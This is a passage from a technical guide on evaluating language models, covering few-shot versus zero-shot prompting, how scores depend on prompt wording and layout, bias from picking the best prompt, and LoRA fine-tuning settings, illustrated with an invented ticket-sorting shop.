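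Worked solutions were standard in math prompts for years, and Cheng and colleagues asked whether they still help. They used GSM8K, with 1,319 school-level word problems, and MATH, with 5,000 competition problems. Their main models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, LLaMA3, Gemma2 and Ministral. In every prompt, with or without examples, they told the model to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

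Open-source programs such as OpenCompass and Open-Instruct scored GSM8K with a faulty rule that took the last number in a reply as the answer. When Cheng and colleagues scored the boxed answer instead, the zero-shot score rose above all the others.

That first comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers corrected the marking only for the zero-shot runs. But keeping the old marking rule for the few-shot runs let them test which part of the examples had led the models to end with the answer. They replaced parts of the examples with "xxx". Scores fell when they masked the questions, and fell further when they masked the solutions but kept the closing phrase "So the answer is". When they masked that phrase as well, the score dropped back to the uncorrected zero-shot level.

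Cheng and colleagues then applied the corrected marking to every run. Eight worked examples rarely beat none, whether they were chosen at random, by similarity to the question, by the complexity of the solution or by one of four other methods. When the researchers varied the number of examples, the few gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 points, or fewer than three problems. On MATH, nearly all the few-shot runs did worse than zero-shot.

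The exceptions were weaker models such as LLaMA3.2-1B, LLaMA2-7B and the original Qwen-7B, presumably because they couldn't reliably produce the steps of a solution. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen2.5-1.5B did best with no examples while the older 7B models needed them.

The examples may have been too simple for strong models, so the researchers tried solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. These generally beat the eight ordinary examples and occasionally beat zero-shot, for example when Qwen2.5-72B was given six Qwen2.5-Max solutions on MATH. But in most settings, replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" or shuffling them made little difference.

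Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples, but one of their own results complicates this. On GSM8K, LLaMA3.1-8B got 183 problems wrong with no examples and 182 wrong with eight, yet only 91 problems were wrong both times. The examples changed many answers while barely changing the total. It is safer to conclude that the examples had no effect on the score, and only in mathematics, the one subject they tested.

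Worked examples can make models trained to reason at length perform worse. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that when an example shares many words with the question but has a different structure, the model may copy the example's steps or even its conclusion. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in absurd versions of everyday situations, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% without examples and between 88% and 98% with them, depending on which rules the researchers had changed.

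There is no general rule that newer models do worse with examples, either. Qiu and colleagues gave models eight correct examples with worked reasoning on hard logic problems, averaging over five runs:

| Model | No examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-4-4B | 61.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0% | 87.1% |

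Base models, which haven't had instruction tuning, often still need examples in the prompt. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on one such model, found that longer worked solutions generally raised scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. For harder problems, the model's developers left out the examples because they can limit how long a model reasons. This worked for some base models, but GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse without examples.

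### How many examples

In experiments by Min and colleagues, four examples gave a clear gain and going beyond eight added little. Models that accept longer prompts can use hundreds. *AdapShot* (2026) increased the number from 0 to 1,024 and found that accuracy often peaked and then fell. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76% on OpenBookQA, a science test, with 256 examples and 73% with 512, then ran out of memory at 1,024. Qwen2.5-7B did best with 256 to 512 examples on most tasks, whereas Llama-3.1-8B stayed between 50% and 60% on a grammar test regardless of the number of examples.

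Many examples still help strong models with some unfamiliar tasks. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) had models track positions on a graph whose points were named after fruit. It suppressed written reasoning, limited replies to 16 tokens, and gave 0, 2, 8 or 32 examples. GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% with 32 examples. A model might do well simply by ruling out some of the fruit, so the paper also tested a version with the walk through the graph shuffled. Scores on the two versions clearly differed, so elimination can't explain the whole gain.

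*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) measured how well models rank patients by their risk of dementia, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.552 with no examples, 0.563 with step-by-step reasoning, and 0.648 with worked examples. With the worked examples, one model focused more on specific signs such as stroke and delirium and less on general ones such as high blood pressure.

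Two examples may be too few to have a reliable effect. *PhysFieldBench* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on 18 tasks about physical fields, such as comparing how fluids flow. Adding two examples raised the score on six tasks, left four unchanged and lowered eight. The average fell from 24.7 to 23.0 on a scale adjusted for guessing, but scores on individual tasks moved by as much as 20 points in either direction, so an evaluator who used only one task could have reported a large gain or a large loss.

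The shop could try 4, 16, 64 and 256 examples on the validation tickets. If a solved ticket takes 40 tokens, 256 of them add about 10,000 tokens to each prompt and about 10 million to a run over the 1,000 test tickets. At 256 examples, the shop should also consider training on those labels, which would allow much shorter prompts.

### The labels behind a "4-shot" score

Choosing and ordering the shop's four examples can use more labels than the four in the prompt. If the shop tried all 24 orders on the 200 validation tickets and kept the best, the result depends on 204 labels. If the software searches the training set for the four solved tickets most similar to each new one, it draws on all 2,000 training labels.

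*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) calls a score "tuned few-shot" when a large labelled set was used to choose the prompt, and "true few-shot" when the evaluator had only the few examples. To measure how much the extra labels help, the paper used LAMA, a test of factual recall, with five examples, nine models and an average of 12 candidate prompts for each of 41 kinds of fact. It compared choosing the prompt by accuracy on held-out questions with choosing it from the five examples alone, by predicting each example from the other four and keeping the prompt that predicted them best.

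The prompts chosen using five examples scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones. They closed 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best, and for most models they beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. For the largest GPT-3, choosing with five examples found the best prompt 21% of the time, against 9% for picking at random. Much of the apparent learning from five examples therefore came from the additional labels used to choose the prompt.

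Choosing the best order also inflates its validation score by chance. Suppose all 24 of the shop's example orders have a true accuracy of 68%. On 200 tickets the standard error is 3.3 points, so if the errors were independent, the best of the 24 would score about 74% on average. The orders share many errors, so the effect would be smaller, but the winning validation score would still be too high. Scoring the winner on the 1,000 test tickets removes this inflation, but the result still depends on the 200 labels.

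A shop that has validation labels can reasonably use them, as long as it reports this, for example as "Four examples, order chosen from 24 on 200 labelled tickets". Perez and colleagues add that a tuned few-shot score should be compared with training on the same total number of labels. A shop with only 204 labelled tickets would therefore compare its score with that of LoRA trained on all 204. If a shop searched all 2,000 labelled tickets for its examples, it can't claim to use less data than LoRA.

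### Where the six points come from

The gap between 62% and 68% could mean that the model learned the form of the answer, the shop's labelling convention, or something about the task itself. The shop can separate these by breaking the results down. These counts are invented:

| Tickets marked correct | No examples | Four examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare class name only (strict rule) | 570 | 676 | 106 |
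| Correct class, in any wording | 620 | 680 | 60 |
| of these, refund requests (120 tickets) | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| of these, all other tickets (880 tickets) | 590 | 600 | 10 |

Under the strict rule, the examples seem to raise the score by 10.6 points. When a person reads the replies that the rule could not, the gain falls to 6 points, so 46 of the 106 extra correct tickets reflect a better answer format. This formatting gain is real if the shop's software accepts only bare class names, but a clearer instruction might achieve the same. It is not evidence that the model has become better at sorting.

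Of the remaining 60 tickets, 50 are refund requests. The lamp example showed that a refund goes to billing even when the underlying problem is a broken delivery, and the model applied this rule to most of the refund tickets. To check this explanation, the shop can add the rule to the zero-shot instruction and rerun the test. If the score rises to about 67%, the original gap came from leaving the rule out of the instruction. The shop can also keep the four example tickets but swap their labels. If the score stays near 68%, the model wasn't relying on those labels, and the rule must have reached it some other way.

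The remaining gain of 10 tickets out of 880 could be due to chance. A larger gain might have meant that the examples helped the model read tickets better, but the shop would first have to rule out the other explanations. The graph and dementia results are better candidates for this kind of learning, since a clearer answer format can hardly explain them.

If the examples had made no difference, the result would also have been ambiguous. The model might already have known the task and the convention, the four examples might have been badly chosen, or gains on some tickets might have cancelled losses on others, as happened with LLaMA3.1-8B on GSM8K. Comparing the two runs ticket by ticket would show which explanation was right.

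## Measuring how far a score depends on the prompt

The shop's zero-shot score of 62% and its few-shot score of 68% each came from a single prompt. A colleague would have worded the instruction differently, and the model might then have scored 58% or 66%. To find out how much the wording matters, the shop can write several prompts with the same meaning, run every test ticket through each of them, and report the median score and the spread (the highest score minus the lowest).

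### Ten wordings of one instruction

Suppose the shop writes nine more zero-shot prompts, such as this one:

```
Which class does this support ticket belong to: billing,
delivery, fault or account? Give only the name of the class.

TICKET
[text of the ticket]

CLASS
```

In this invented run, the ten prompts score 55, 57, 59, 60, 61, 62, 62, 64, 66 and 69% on the 1,000 test tickets, all marked the same way. The median is 61.5% and the spread is 14 points. The original prompt is an ordinary one. But the model scores higher with the best wording and no examples (69%) than with the original wording and four examples (68%). To see what the examples contribute, the shop should run each of the ten wordings with and without the same four examples, in the same order, and look at the ten differences.

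The prompts have to be equivalent. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires all variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. A prompt that adds "refund requests always go to billing" is not equivalent, because it gives the model a fact that the others leave out.

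Some of the spread between prompts is due to chance. If ten prompts were equally good and their errors were independent, their best and worst scores on 1,000 tickets would still differ by about 4.7 points on average. The shop's 14-point spread is too large to be due to chance alone. Unlike the median, the spread also tends to grow as the evaluator tries more prompts, so it means little unless the report gives their number.

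Testing more tickets does not help much with wording. Messing's formula for the uncertainty of an average score has many terms, but the two that matter most here are

variance of the average ≈ (ticket variance) / N + (prompt variance) / V

where N is the number of tickets and V the number of prompts. The ten scores above have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. With one prompt and 1,000 tickets, the standard error is therefore about √(1.5² + 4.1²) = 4.4 points, not the 1.5 that the simple formula gives. Labelling 9,000 more tickets would reduce it only to about 4.2. Running ten prompts on the original 1,000 tickets takes the same number of model replies and reduces it to about 2.0. This assumes that the ten wordings are a fair sample of those a sensible person might write.

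*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) presents PromptEval, a method that estimates how scores are distributed over 100 MMLU prompt templates using only as much computation as running two of them in full. It pools information across templates and questions, so no template needs a full run.

### FormatSpread and the layout of a prompt

In 2023, researchers showed that a model's score could depend heavily on details as small as a colon. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, left the wording alone and changed only the layout. Their tool, FormatSpread, starts with a grammar, a set of rules that generates equivalent layouts. Each field in a prompt has a descriptor (such as "Ticket"), a separator (such as a colon and a space) and a slot for the text. The rules allow changes to the capitals in the descriptor,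 the separator, the spacing between fields and the way a list numbers its items. These three layouts of the shop's prompt would count as equivalent:

```
Ticket: [text]
Class: [answer]

TICKET - [text]
CLASS - [answer]

ticket [text] || class [answer]
```

If two separators match in the original layout, they have to change together, which keeps the results looking like something a person might write.

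Testing hundreds of layouts in full takes a great many replies, so FormatSpread searches for the best and the worst with a limited number. It keeps a tally of right and wrong answers for each layout, which implies a range of plausible accuracies. In each round it draws one value at random from every layout's range and tests the layout with the highest draw on a small batch of new items. A layout with a poor record rarely gets the highest draw, so it uses few replies, while one with a short record has a wide range and still gets tested. FormatSpread uses half of its replies to find the best layout and the other half to find the worst, starting the second search from the tallies already collected. For a task with 2,500 test items and 320 layouts, a full test would take 800,000 replies. FormatSpread used 5% of that and came within 2 points of the true spread.

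Sclar and colleagues tried ten random prompt layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five fixed examples in the prompt. The median spread between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, and on several tasks it was above 70. In one case, LLaMA-2-7B scored 4.3% when colons followed the words "passage" and "answer" and 82.6% when they didn't. The spread persisted with larger models, instruction tuning and more examples. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 layouts per task, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

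Luck accounts for part of the median figure, as it does for the shop's ten prompts, but it can't explain a spread of 70.

The layout could also change which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points under one layout, there was about a 14% probability that another layout would reverse their order by at least 2 points. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant, so two evaluators using different layouts would have confidently reached opposite conclusions about which model was better in general.

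No rule of thumb predicted which layouts would do well. Changing one feature at a time and keeping whatever helps, as many people do when adjusting prompts, is also a poor strategy here. Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did about a third of the time, as often as it would with shuffled scores.

### What newer models do

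The models in that study are now old. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested eight more recent ones, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA) in ways that should not change the answer, in four groups:

- Word-level changes add typos or extra spaces, drop common words such as "the", or split and merge words.
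- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Added context gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, reword the question.

They also checked whether the changes removed information needed to answer the questions. For the four riskiest kinds of change, a language model judged 2,400 altered questions and found five that had lost such information. Its judgments matched those of human experts 94% of the time.

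The table gives each model's average accuracy on the original questions, followed by the number of points it lost under the worst change in each group. The prompts contained no examples.

| Model | Original | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
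| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.6 points over the four groups, and GPT-5 lost 5.1. The GPT-5 figures are for the August 2025 version at its lowest reasoning setting. Romanou and colleagues chose that setting because many evaluations use it to save money, and they expect GPT-5 would do better with more reasoning.

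The word-level figures look alarming, but they measure how a model copes with very messy input, which is not the shop's question. The default typo program altered each word with a probability of one half. That test is relevant to tickets that customers type on their phones. The paraphrase column shows how much the choice of a clean, sensible wording matters, and there four of these five models lost less than a point. GPT-5 lost more, but its figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

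Asking Claude Opus 4.5 for step-by-step reasoning reduced its average loss across typos, dropped words and extra spaces only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. These losses are smaller than the one in the table partly because they are averages rather than the worst case. The comparison also left out questions where the software could not find an answer. Reasoning raised accuracy on both clean and altered questions, so it is still worth using, but it doesn't replace testing several prompts.

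Prompt changes that don't hurt scores on multiple-choice questions can ruin scores on other tasks. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 37% to 1% under word-level changes because models copied the stray spaces into their code, which then failed to run. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, added context raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by 12 points, which suggests that the ordinary prompt was a poor one for that model.

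### Whether models keep their order

Romanou and colleagues also ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each change. A single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases, though a swap between two neighbouring models was enough to count. In the zero-shot tests, the rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) ranged from 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation to 0.63 for line breaks at the ends of the prompt.

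Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in *MÖVE*, a German benchmark of models for public administration. They had 15 models summarise 850 EU legal documents with three prompts, from generic to highly specific, and scored the summaries from 0 to 1 on a combination of three quality measures. Changing the prompt moved a typical model's score by 0.034, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. The more specific prompts also gave the models extra information, so the effect of wording alone was probably smaller still.

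However, the 14% depends on which models are compared. These ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and large differences between models make any prompt effect look small by comparison. Some models still moved by up to seven places out of 15, because many in the middle had scores only 0.01 or 0.02 apart. The top and bottom groups stayed separate under all three prompts. Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, averaged 0.68, so about 84% of pairs kept their order.

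When a language model does the marking, the wording of its instructions causes similar swaps. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models by how often they gave harmful answers, using 12 versions of the marking prompt. The average τ was 0.89. The middle four models changed places, but the safest and least safe hardly ever did. Individual marks can be far less stable than rankings. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured agreement between marks on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement was 0.89 across five runs of the same marking prompt, but fell to between 0.26 and 0.69 across five rewordings, depending on what the models were marking. People who worked from the same rewordings agreed at 0.80.

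A gap of 20 points between two models will hold under almost any reasonable prompt, but a gap of 2 points may not. Giving every model the same prompt doesn't make a small gap reliable. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that the best template for one model was also the best for another on only about 30% of datasets. It's fairer to run all the models on the same ten prompts and compare their median scores.

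### Splitting the variance

Two prompts can get the same score while disagreeing about individual tickets, and the spread misses this. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variation in a model's marks into a part that comes from the items, some being harder than others, and a part that comes from the prompts. Put the marks in a table with one row per item and one column per prompt, writing 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Then

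variance of all marks = variance of the row averages + average of the variances within rows

Here is an invented case with four tickets and three prompts:

| Ticket | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Row average | Variance within row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.111 |

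Half of the twelve marks are 1, so their total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The row averages differ from 0.5 by 0.5, 0.167, 0.167 and 0.5, so their variance is 0.139. The remaining 0.111, or 44% of the total, is the average variance within rows. It comes from the prompt, because tickets B and C are right with some wordings and wrong with others. Every prompt still scores 50%, so the spread is zero.

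Romanou and colleagues call this share brittleness. In their tests, it was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Brittleness depends on which changes the evaluator includes, so a harsher set of typos would raise it for every model.

The share is also an upper limit, because each prompt was run only once. If a model's answers vary from run to run, some of the changes that look like prompt effects would have happened with the same prompt. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), repeated runs of one prompt accounted for 34% of the variance in how many ideas a model produced, and differences between prompts for only 4%. For the originality of the ideas, repeated runs accounted for 11% and differences between prompts for 36%. An evaluator can separate the two effects by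 running each prompt several times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly separates the variance due to the choice of questions from the variance due to randomness in the answers.

On MMLU, Messing found that prompts explained only 2.7% of the variance, with accuracy between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings, while Romanou and colleagues found that prompts explained more than half. These results seem to conflict, but the studies used different models, changed the prompts in different ways and measured different things. Messing's figure describes the average score, while Romanou and colleagues' figure describes individual answers. In the small table above, the prompts have no effect on the average because ticket C gains what ticket B loses under prompt 2. Over thousands of questions, such changes largely cancel out.

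The spread shows the shop how far its reported accuracy could move with a different wording. The variance within rows shows how often a change in wording would send a customer's ticket to a different team, which the customer will care about even if average accuracy stays the same.

### Reporting the best of ten prompts

If the shop reported the 69%, it would be choosing a prompt and scoring it on the same tickets. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this biases the score upwards.

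If all the prompts are equally good and their errors are independent, the expected gain from luck is the standard error multiplied by a number that depends on how many prompts there are. For ten prompts that number is 1.54. With a true accuracy of 62%, the best of ten would score 1.535 × 1.54 = 2.4 points too high on the 1,000 test tickets. The gain in points grows with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of tickets:

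| Prompts tried | 1,000 tickets | 200 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 8.6 |

If the scores share some of their error, so that their errors have correlation ρ, the figures in the table shrink by a factor of √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve them, so the best of ten scores would be 1.2 points too high.

The shop's prompts clearly differ in quality, and most of the best prompt's lead is probably real. The ten scores have a variance of 17.2 squared points, of which chance contributes at most 2.4, so true differences between the prompts account for at least 86%. The best prompt beats the median by 7.5 points, and about 6.5 of those should remain on new tickets, giving it an expected score of about 68%. If the shop had measured the same lead on only 200 tickets, chance would contribute up to 11.8 to the variance,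 and only about 4 of the 7.5 points would remain.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) chose the best of several rewritten prompts on one set of items, then measured its lead again on separate items. In nine settings, which used 8 to 256 items to choose the prompt, the lead shrank by about as much as a simple model of random noise implied.

The best-scoring prompt often changes with the sample of questions. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 prompts on five random samples of the same benchmark. With 200 MMLU questions per sample, Mistral-7B had a different best prompt every time. Qwen2.5-7B's rankings agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.86, but four different prompts came first. The bad prompts were easy to identify, but the good ones were hard to tell apart. Du and colleagues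 tried subtracting a penalty from the scores of prompts whose results varied a lot between samples. On 50 GSM8K problems this raised Qwen's accuracy on a new sample from 22.8% to 31.2%, but on 100 MMLU questions it lowered Mistral's from 60.8% to 58.4%.

The shop avoids the bias by choosing its prompt on the validation tickets, even if the choice is sometimes wrong. An evaluator with no separate validation set can split the test items at random, choose the prompt on one part and score it on the other, then repeat this with many splits and average the results.

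*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) turns repeated splitting into a formal method with confidence intervals. It estimates how well a given way of choosing prompts works on new items, rather than how well one prompt did when it came top partly by luck. The method gives higher-scoring prompts on the shortlist more weight, but by default the weights are nearly equal. If the scores run from 0 to 1, a prompt at 69% gets only 15% more weight than one at 55%. The result is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and an evaluator who plans to use only the top prompt would need weights that favour high scores much more strongly.

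Published scores may already reflect some of this selection. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) studied six embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. They ran about 40 prompts on each of 11 tasks and found that most of the models' published scores were above the median score they measured. This need not be deliberate, since a developer may report the result from the prompt that worked best during development. One model rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults. The researchers could put any of the six models first by giving it its best prompts and the others their worst.

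Sclar and colleagues accept that a single layout is enough for someone building a system who has found one that works. By that standard, the shop can report one score for the prompt it will use. But to say how well the model sorts tickets, or that examples improve its sorting, the shop should report the median and spread over all ten wordings.

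## Running a LoRA evaluation

The first two settings change only the prompt. In the third, the shop trains an adapter on its 2,000 labelled tickets and then tests the model with the plain zero-shot prompt. In the invented example, a careful run scores 81%, compared with 62% for the original model with no examples in the prompt and 68% with four. A careless run with the same model and tickets can score 70%, or produce a score of 82% when the true score is 81%.

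### What the training changes

A language model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning may adjust every number in a matrix W. LoRA freezes W and adds a second matrix to it:

W′ = W + (α / r) BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W. Training adjusts only A and B. The evaluator chooses the rank r, usually a small number, and the scaling constant α. With r = 1, B is a single column and A a single row:

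```
B = 1      A = 3 1 0      BA = 3 1 0
    0                          0 0 0
    2                          6 2 0
```

At rank 1, six trained numbers determine all nine entries of a 3×3 matrix BA, but each row must be a multiple of the same row. At rank r, BA is the sum of r such matrices, so a higher rank allows more complicated changes to the weights.

At a fixed rank, LoRA saves a larger share of the parameters as the matrix grows. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B together hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The saving in computation is smaller. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments that the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, counts 3N² multiplications for full training of an N by N matrix on one input and 2N² + 6Nr for LoRA at rank r. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, LoRA needs about 67% as many multiplications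 as full training.

Hu and colleagues start A with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and training begins from exactly the original model. Starting both matrices with random numbers would alter the model before training, and starting both with zeros would prevent any training, because the gradient for each matrix is multiplied by the other.

The shop can use this to test its software before paying for any training. With an untrained adapter attached and the temperature at 0, the model should give the same answers on the validation tickets as it does without the adapter. If many answers change, something is wrong with the prompt template or the loading of the model.

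The adapter's product BA is multiplied by α/r before it is added to W. Dividing by r turns the sum of r tables into an average, so early in training the change to W is about the same size at any rank. But published recipes scale BA very differently. An example in Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret* uses r = 256 and α = 16, which multiplies BA by about 0.06. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) uses r = 64 and α = 32, which gives 0.5. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) divides by √r instead, so its r = 16 and α = 64 give 16. A learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, therefore can't be copied from one recipe to another without the rank, α and the scaling rule.

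### Making the training file match the test

Each training record should contain the prompt exactly as it will appear in the test, followed by the label, because small differences can change the result. When Alderete and colleagues changed only the spaces and quotation marks in their test prompts, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning on one model stayed between 2.0 and 2.2 points. Putting the prompts in capitals had a much larger effect, moving LoRA on another model from 2.8 points behind full fine-tuning to 2.9 points ahead.

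Training and test prompts can also differ without anyone noticing. Franklin (2026), in *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching*, trained on 3,000 records, 913 of which included a block of background text. The test prompts omitted this text for the 130 of 500 items that had it. Every method faced the same mismatch, so the comparison between them holds, but the scores are partly based on prompts in a format the models had not seen in training.

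The shop should also check that its software trains the model to stop after the label. Some programs use one token both to pad short records and to mark the end of the text. Franklin notes that if they leave padding out of the training loss, they leave out the end marker too. A model trained that way might write "billing" correctly and then keep going, and the shop's strict marking rule would reject the reply.

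If a ticket is long, software that cuts records at a fixed length may remove the final "Class:" line. Alderete and colleagues avoided this by shortening the user's text before adding the fixed wording.

### Choosing the settings

With only 200 validation tickets, the shop can't tune everything. It makes sense to fix the choices that published experiments have largely settled and use the training runs to tune the learning rate.

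The choice of layers to adapt also affects the result. A model's attention layers combine information from different tokens, and its feed-forward layers process each token separately. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention layers, and many people copied them. Thinking Machines found that this works worse, even when the number of trained values is about the same. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attention-only adapter of rank 256 did worse than a feed-forward adapter of rank 128, although both had about a quarter of a billion trained values. The shop should adapt both kinds of layer.

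Rank matters less on a small dataset. O'Neill and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 5,000 examples and compared validation loss, the average of −log of the probability that the model gives to each correct token. Compared with rank 64, loss was 0.006 to 0.010 higher at rank 8 and within 0.003 at rank 32, while rank 128 improved it by less than 0.001. A difference of 0.01 means the model gives correct tokens about 1% less probability on average, which would rarely change a ticket's class. A higher rank can even reduce accuracy. Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping, in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, found that validation accuracy fell once the adapter's changes became too spread out, at a point that depended on the task and the model.

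The shop's 2,000 labels also carry at most 4,000 bits of information, since picking one class out of four takes at most two bits. Thinking Machines cites research in which a network stored about two bits per trained value. By that estimate, the 131,072 values for a single matrix could hold more than 60 times as much information as the labels, so rank 16 is plenty.

In Hugging Face's training software, the whole set-up takes a few lines:

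```
LoraConfig(r=16, lora_alpha=32, target_modules="all-linear")

SFTConfig(learning_rate=2e-4, num_train_epochs=2,
          per_device_train_batch_size=16, seed=1)
```

`all-linear` adapts both kinds of layer. The batch size is the number of tickets used in each training step. Here it gives 125 steps per epoch, which is one pass through the 2,000 tickets. Thinking Machines found that large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and Hugging Face's guide recommends staying below 32.

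O'Neill and colleagues offer a rough guide to the number of epochs. On 5,000 examples, validation loss was lowest after about two epochs and rose steadily up to eight. Meanwhile, the score on the task held steady or improved, but the models became worse at following general instructions. Replacing repeated passes with new examples lowered the loss in every comparison, so a shop with time to spare should label more tickets rather than train for longer.

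### How a copied learning rate costs 11 points

Suppose the shop's engineer has always used a learning rate of 0.00002 for full fine-tuning and uses the same rate for LoRA. The model scores 70% on the test tickets. The shop would conclude that training on 2,000 labels adds two points to the score from a four-example prompt, and might reasonably decide that training isn't worth the trouble.

A search on the validation tickets shows what went wrong. These are invented averages over three runs at each rate:

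| Learning rate | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.00002 (copied) | 69.5% |
| 0.00006 | 75.0% |
| 0.0002 | 81.5% |
| 0.0006 | 80.5% |
| 0.002 | 58.0% |

Thinking Machines trained 14 Llama and Qwen models at a range of learning rates and found that the best rate for LoRA was about 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The ratio varies, though. O'Neill and colleagues, with a different schedule and data, got about 33. For very short runs, Thinking Machines suggests about 15, because the adapter's B matrix starts at zero and the adapter has little effect until B has grown.

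The best learning rate can also depend on rank. With α fixed at 32, Thinking Machines found that the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. But some people set α to twice the rank, which keeps the multiplier at 2 as the sum of tables gets longer. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) used that convention on a mathematics dataset, and the best rate with the common Adam optimiser fell from 0.001 at rank 2 to 0.00007 at rank 512.

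A learning rate copied from another LoRA project can also be too high. Alderete and colleagues took 0.0002 from earlier work, but a later search found that their model did best at a quarter of that rate. The borrowed rate had scored 3.4 points lower on the validation set. Full fine-tuning lost only 0.2 points from its own borrowed rate. LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate, so comparisons without tuning tend to favor full fine-tuning.

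In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers that proposed improved versions of LoRA and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. When they tuned it properly for nine of those versions and for ordinary LoRA, the best results of all ten were within one or two percent of one another.

The shop needs a search rule it can write down in advance. *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026) keeps the learning rate with the best average on the validation set. If that rate is the highest or lowest tried, it tries one more beyond it, and if the best rate is still at the edge, it reports that. When rates nearly tie, it runs each one three more times. In the shop's table, 0.0002 and 0.0006 nearly tie, and after three more runs each, 0.0002 is still ahead.

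Even without a search, two signs suggest that the learning rate is too low: the training loss is still falling steadily when the run ends, and the model's answers look much like its zero-shot answers. A learning rate that is too high can leave the model worse than when it started. Of the 1,008 runs in the main sweep by O'Neill and colleagues, 38 ended with a higher validation loss than the model had before fine-tuning, all of them LoRA runs at the highest learning rate tested.

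### Several seeds, one test

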